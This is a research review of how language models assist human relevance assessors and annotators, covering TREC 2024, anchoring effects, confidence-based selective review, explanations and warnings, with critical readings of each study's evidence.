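TREC 2024 provided a large test of assisted judging with a real language model and real relevance judgements. Nineteen teams entered 77 runs, each consisting of one system's ranked lists of passages for 301 queries. The organisers collected the top 20 passages from every run, and Upadhyay and colleagues compared four ways of grading them:

- **Fully manual:** NIST assessors graded every passage for 27 queries and never saw GPT-4o's grades.
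- **Filtering:** For 29 other queries, the organisers removed the passages that GPT-4o had graded 0. Assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades.
- **Post-editing:** For another 30 queries, the organisers removed the zeros and sorted the remaining passages by GPT-4o's grade. Assessors knew the grade of each group and could change it for any passage.
- **Fully automatic:** GPT-4o graded the passages for all 301 queries.

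In post-editing, people see the model's score before they judge a passage. With filtering, they judge independently, but only the passages left after the model's zeros are removed. Removing passages the model scored zero cut the average number people had to judge per query from 305 to 188 with filtering and from 332 to 195 with post-editing.

The researchers then ranked the 77 runs by each set of grades. They expected that rankings based on assisted grades might be closer to the fully manual ranking than GPT-4o's ranking was, but saw no obvious difference. They concluded that the extra cost of involving people brought no clear benefit.

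This result probably has three causes. GPT-4o's ranking already correlated with the manual one at 0.89 (Kendall's tau), so assessors had little room to improve it. Individual corrections also largely cancel out in a run's average result. Finally, assessors never saw the passages that GPT-4o had graded 0, so they couldn't correct the grade of any that were relevant.

The comparison also put the assisted grades at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o and the unassisted assessors graded the same 27 queries while the assisted assessors graded different ones. Two sets of queries will rank systems somewhat differently even if the same person grades both, so similar correlations could hide a real improvement.

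#### What seeing the grades did to assessors

A second analysis is closer to the reviewer's situation. Upadhyay and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with each group of assessors' grades, both over all the group's queries together and within single queries. These figures use nDCG@20, which covers each run's top 20 passages:

| How assessors worked | Correlation with GPT-4o's ranking, all queries together | Average correlation within a single query |
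|---|---|---|
| fully manual | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| filtering, grades hidden | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| post-editing, grades visible | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Seeing the grades made little difference to agreement over all queries together, but within single queries, agreement was clearly higher when assessors saw them. Neither assisted group judged the documents that GPT-4o had graded zero, so the main planned difference between the groups was whether the grades were visible. This suggests that a language model's scores can sway professional relevance assessors, not just crowdworkers. However, the assessors chose their own queries and the groups graded different ones, so the queries may explain some of the difference.

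With post-editing, the assessors changed many of the grades they were shown. They marked an average of 46 of the 195 passages per query (24 per cent) as not relevant, although GPT-4o had given all of them at least a 1. When the grades were hidden, they marked 28 per cent as not relevant. With post-editing, they also lowered 182 passages from the top grade to the second and raised 75 from a 1 to the top grade. For a query about the changes Marius made in Rome, GPT-4o gave the top grade to a list of clues that described him without naming him. The assessor marked the list as not relevant, but Upadhyay and colleagues thought that GPT-4o had made the correct inference.

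### Whether a model's grades can be the standard

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that people add little if the purpose is to rank systems. Automatic grading also covered all 301 queries, while the unassisted assessors covered 27. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject the conclusion that GPT-4o's grades can therefore replace human ones.

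Their first objection is that a high overall correlation hides disagreement about the best systems. Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of systems the two rankings put in opposite orders:

share of pairs in opposite orders = (1 − tau) / 2

A tau of 0.89 means that the rankings disagree on only about 6 per cent of pairs, but many of the pairs compared match a good system with a poor one, which almost any method would rank correctly. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, so the rankings disagreed on about 24 per cent of pairs. Researchers who want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones need accurate rankings of the top systems. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance may explain some of these differences, since people graded only 27 queries.

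They also argue that anyone can exploit a grading method that uses a known model. The team WaterlooClarke did this deliberately. It gathered passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. The resulting run came fifth under automatic grading and 28th under manual grading.

The same thing could happen without any intent to cheat. Clarke and Dietz simulated a year in which every team used GPT-4o's grades to re-sort its results before submitting them. Re-sorting improved the systems' scores by human grades, so the model was useful for ranking passages. But its grades became much worse for comparing systems. Tau between automatic and manual evaluation fell to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the two evaluations disagreed on most pairs of systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by GPT-4o's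 grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones.

Clarke and Dietz argue, more basically, that scoring a passage for evaluation is the same operation as scoring it for ranking. A search system exists to serve people, so only people can say whether a passage is useful to them. A model that predicts their judgements well is a good ranking method, but that doesn't make its predictions the standard for judging other predictions.

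These objections to fully automatic grading are convincing, especially when it is used to compare new systems that use similar models. They don't show that assisted grading is better, because Clarke and Dietz leave the two assisted arrangements aside. If visible scores draw assessors towards the model, the assessors' grades will probably also favour systems built on that model.

To find out how often the model is wrong, the reviewer needs some judgements that she made without seeing its scores. The scores may be good enough for choosing which abstracts to read first, but they aren't necessarily a reliable guide to the model's mistakes.

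### Approving labels without scrutiny

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz explains why adding a person to check a model's labels may achieve little. People can anchor on the model's answer, and those who are overworked or short of time may approve it almost automatically. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls such approval the "Rubber-Stamp Effect".

Dietz adds that some developers feed people's corrections back into the model as examples. If people have approved wrong labels, the model then learns from its own errors as if they were correct. The essay cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. The essay reports no new experiment on relevance, though, and the TREC assessors changed many of GPT-4o's grades. Those assessors were trained professionals, and busy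 reviewers may not usually check grades as carefully.

Judging first avoids this problem, but Dietz points out that it leaves people without support in a difficult and tiring task. They overlook information and interpret the same instructions differently. Their criteria can also change as they work, which Shankar and colleagues called "criteria drift" in 2024. The reviewer might begin by excluding every trial with middle-aged participants, then decide after 200 abstracts that a trial with some older participants should count. Her first 200 decisions would then follow a different rule from the rest, even though no score had influenced her.

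In Dietz's preferred solution, people decide which pieces of information matter and a model searches the texts for them. Our reviewer could specify that an abstract must mention a randomised trial, participants over 60, a measure of sleep and a memory test. The model would mark where each item appears, and she would check the marks. She would still depend on the model to find the information, but she would have set the criteria herself. A missing item is also easier to check than an overall score of 80. Dietz presents this method as promising but does not compare its error rate with those of the other arrangements.

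### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

*Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) tested selective review on a task close to judging relevance. When a query is ambiguous, a search engine can ask the user a multiple-choice question. The researchers used 1,034 query-question pairs that crowdworkers had already rated from 1 to 5 for preference, overall quality, coverage, diversity and the order of the options.

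Four real language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, rated the same items and stated how confident they were in each rating. The system chose cases for human review as follows:

1. It combined the four models' ratings by majority vote.
2. It calculated the average of their stated confidence and its standard deviation, which measures how far the four figures were spread out.
3. It accepted the combined rating if the average was high enough and the spread small enough.
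4. It sent every other case to a person.

The researchers set the two cut-offs separately for each kind of rating, using a 10 per cent sample that people had labelled. They looked for the cut-offs that needed the least human work while keeping a kappa of at least 0.7 with the crowd's ratings, using a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. For preference ratings, the cut-offs were an average confidence of at least 90 per cent and a standard deviation of no more than 14 points.

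With these rules, people had to make 45 per cent fewer preference ratings and 24 to 30 per cent fewer ratings of each of the other four kinds. These figures exclude the 10 per cent sample. If people also have to label it, the reduction falls to about 41 per cent for preference and to between 22 and 27 per cent for the others.

#### How good the accepted ratings were

The final ratings agreed well with the crowd's, with kappas between 0.76 and 0.85, while no single model exceeded 0.38. But no reviewers took part in the test. Whenever the system flagged a case, the researchers inserted the crowd's existing rating. They also measured accuracy against the crowd's ratings, so every flagged case automatically counted as correct.

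The study's counts give a rough estimate of how often the unreviewed model ratings matched the crowd's. For preference, 795 of the 1,034 final ratings matched. All 239 mismatches must have come from the roughly 465 model ratings that the system accepted without review, so only about half of those matched. About three quarters of the mismatches were only one point off. For coverage, fewer than a third of the accepted ratings matched exactly.

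Some of these mismatches may be matters of taste, since the ratings were subjective. But the high overall agreement came mostly from the crowd's ratings and is weak evidence that high confidence identified the cases that were safe to accept. The standard deviation doesn't fully solve this problem, because it measures how much the models differ in their confidence, not in their ratings. If two models were 95 per cent sure of a 2 and two others were 95 per cent sure of a 5, the standard deviation would be zero.

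*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes earlier work that took a similar approach to relevance judgements, in which researchers adjusted a model's scores using a small number of human relevance grades, aiming to leave only low-confidence cases to people. This adjustment matters because the relevance models that Yu and colleagues tested were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A reviewer who uses selective review should also check a random sample of the confident cases, including some that the model would exclude.

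The crowdworkers had rated their items before these models existed, so the reported savings apply to reviewers who judge the uncertain cases without seeing the model's answer. A reviewer who sees the model's score for each uncertain abstract could be swayed by it where the model is least reliable.

### Passages and explanations

A tool can also show material to help people check the model's output. The experiments on such aids used other tasks, so their results may not fully apply to relevance scores.

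Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers also had the model write plausible wrong answers, so that about 30 per cent of the answers each participant saw were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

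| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the explanations might seem to save time at little cost. The last row shows otherwise. With 30 per cent of the answers wrong, the published figures imply that

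share of wrong answers accepted = (answers accepted − correct judgements + 0.30) / 0.60

For people shown explanations, this gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60, or about 60 per cent. They accepted far more wrong answers than the other groups, but they also accepted nearly all the right ones, and most answers were right. If half the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 69 per cent of answers correctly with explanations, compared with 82 per cent with either passages or the full article.

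High relevance scores can be wrong much more often than the answers in this experiment were. In the earlier example of a model that overrates abstracts, only 19 per cent of the abstracts with high scores were relevant. An aid that makes people more willing to accept the model's output would do more harm in that case than the overall accuracy in this experiment suggests.

The explanations were probably more one-sided than participants realised. Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained that an answer was incorrect. But participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was right, and they couldn't open the article to check for themselves. A rationale written to defend a relevance score may be one-sided too, and rationales made MIT Solve's screeners more likely to follow GPT-4's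 subjective rejections. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give the case for and against an answer.

Passages also had a weakness. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, people who saw passages rejected it more often than people who saw the full text. The researchers suspect that people preferred to say no when the passages didn't contain enough information to decide. An abstract is already short, so retrieved passages would probably help the reviewer more when she screens complete papers. A highlighted paragraph about the participants could save her from searching through 20 pages, but she would still need the full text if the paragraph didn't answer her question.

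### Showing which claims have support

The interface in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) breaks a language model's answer into separate claims and matches them with evidence from the source papers. It marks claims in the answer that have no support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

Twenty-six researchers at NASA used both PaperTrail and an ordinary interface with links to source passages. They edited drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. These were writing tasks, not relevance judgements.

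On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the model was 3.68 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface, but participants kept about as much of the model's text with either one. On a measure where 1 means a draft stayed unchanged, the averages were 0.75 and 0.73, a difference well within chance.

Participants rated PaperTrail as harder to use, and the guideline of 20 minutes per task left limited time to learn it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the effort of using the interface may have taken attention away from editing. They also think its openness may have reassured some people even as they became warier of the model.

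The measure of behaviour may also have missed useful changes, because it counts how many words a person edited, not whether the edits corrected anything. Someone who found and fixed one wrong number in a 300-word draft would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. So the study shows that lower trust didn't lead to more rewriting, but PaperTrail may still have helped people correct errors. Researchers studying relevance scores could avoid this problem by counting how often people override wrong scores and how often they override right ones.

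### Displayed confidence

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) studied how seeing an AI's confidence affects people. They asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to assess breast ultrasound images with help from a classifier that was right about 81 per cent of the time. The classifier labelled each image as healthy, benign or malignant. After a round in which clinicians saw only its suggestions, they also saw the probability it gave to each label.

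Compared with seeing no probabilities, seeing a highest probability below 90 per cent lowered clinicians' agreement with the classifier by 0.19 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.16 points. They also took longer. Probabilities of 90 per cent or more raised agreement by 0.11 points and trust by 0.10, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes a substantial increase in trust.

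Low confidence may therefore make people more careful, while high confidence may not make them much more trusting, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The estimated effects were all small, and with so few participants the study could easily have missed a real increase. Every clinician also completed the conditions in the same order. The classifier was probably less confident on images that were hard to read, so clinicians might have doubted its suggestions on those images even without seeing a probability.

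Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy, which they attribute to over-reliance. But they estimate a drop of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence, which they call significant, and a larger drop of 8.7 points with low confidence, which they call non-significant. The two significance values may be swapped in the table, so this result is poor evidence of over-reliance.

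If people look more closely when the model's confidence is low, displaying that confidence helps only if it is low on the items the model gets wrong. When a relevance model is overconfident, a figure based on past results, such as "19 of 100 abstracts with this score were relevant", would be more useful to the reviewer, although these experiments did not test such a display.

### Warning people about anchoring

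Adding a warning takes less work than building a new interface, but a warning seems to have had little effect in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). Six analysts read plans by school principals in Missouri and decided which of 13 topics appeared in each passage. This is close to judging relevance because the analysts matched texts to stated descriptions, but they didn't grade how well a text met a need.

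Each analyst worked on some plans without help, some with topics suggested by a real language model, and some with suggestions and a warning to be sceptical because the suggestions could anchor their judgement.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's topics | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
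| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the model by almost 19 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by only two points. The study had six analysts, too few to establish whether even that reduction was real, but its results make it unlikely that a warning of this kind removes most of the effect.

The analysts worked faster after the warning, though more careful checking would probably have slowed them down. Akter and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have been relying on the suggestions despite the warning. But the analysts always did the plans with the warning last, so they may have become quicker with practice.

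Some of the added agreement may also have been justified. The researchers treated the analysts' unaided labels as correct, so they couldn't tell when a suggestion had pointed out a topic that an analyst had missed. A warning to be sceptical doesn't show people which suggestions are wrong either. If the reviewer saw a notice that said "scores may be inaccurate", she would still have to read the abstracts to find out which scores were wrong.
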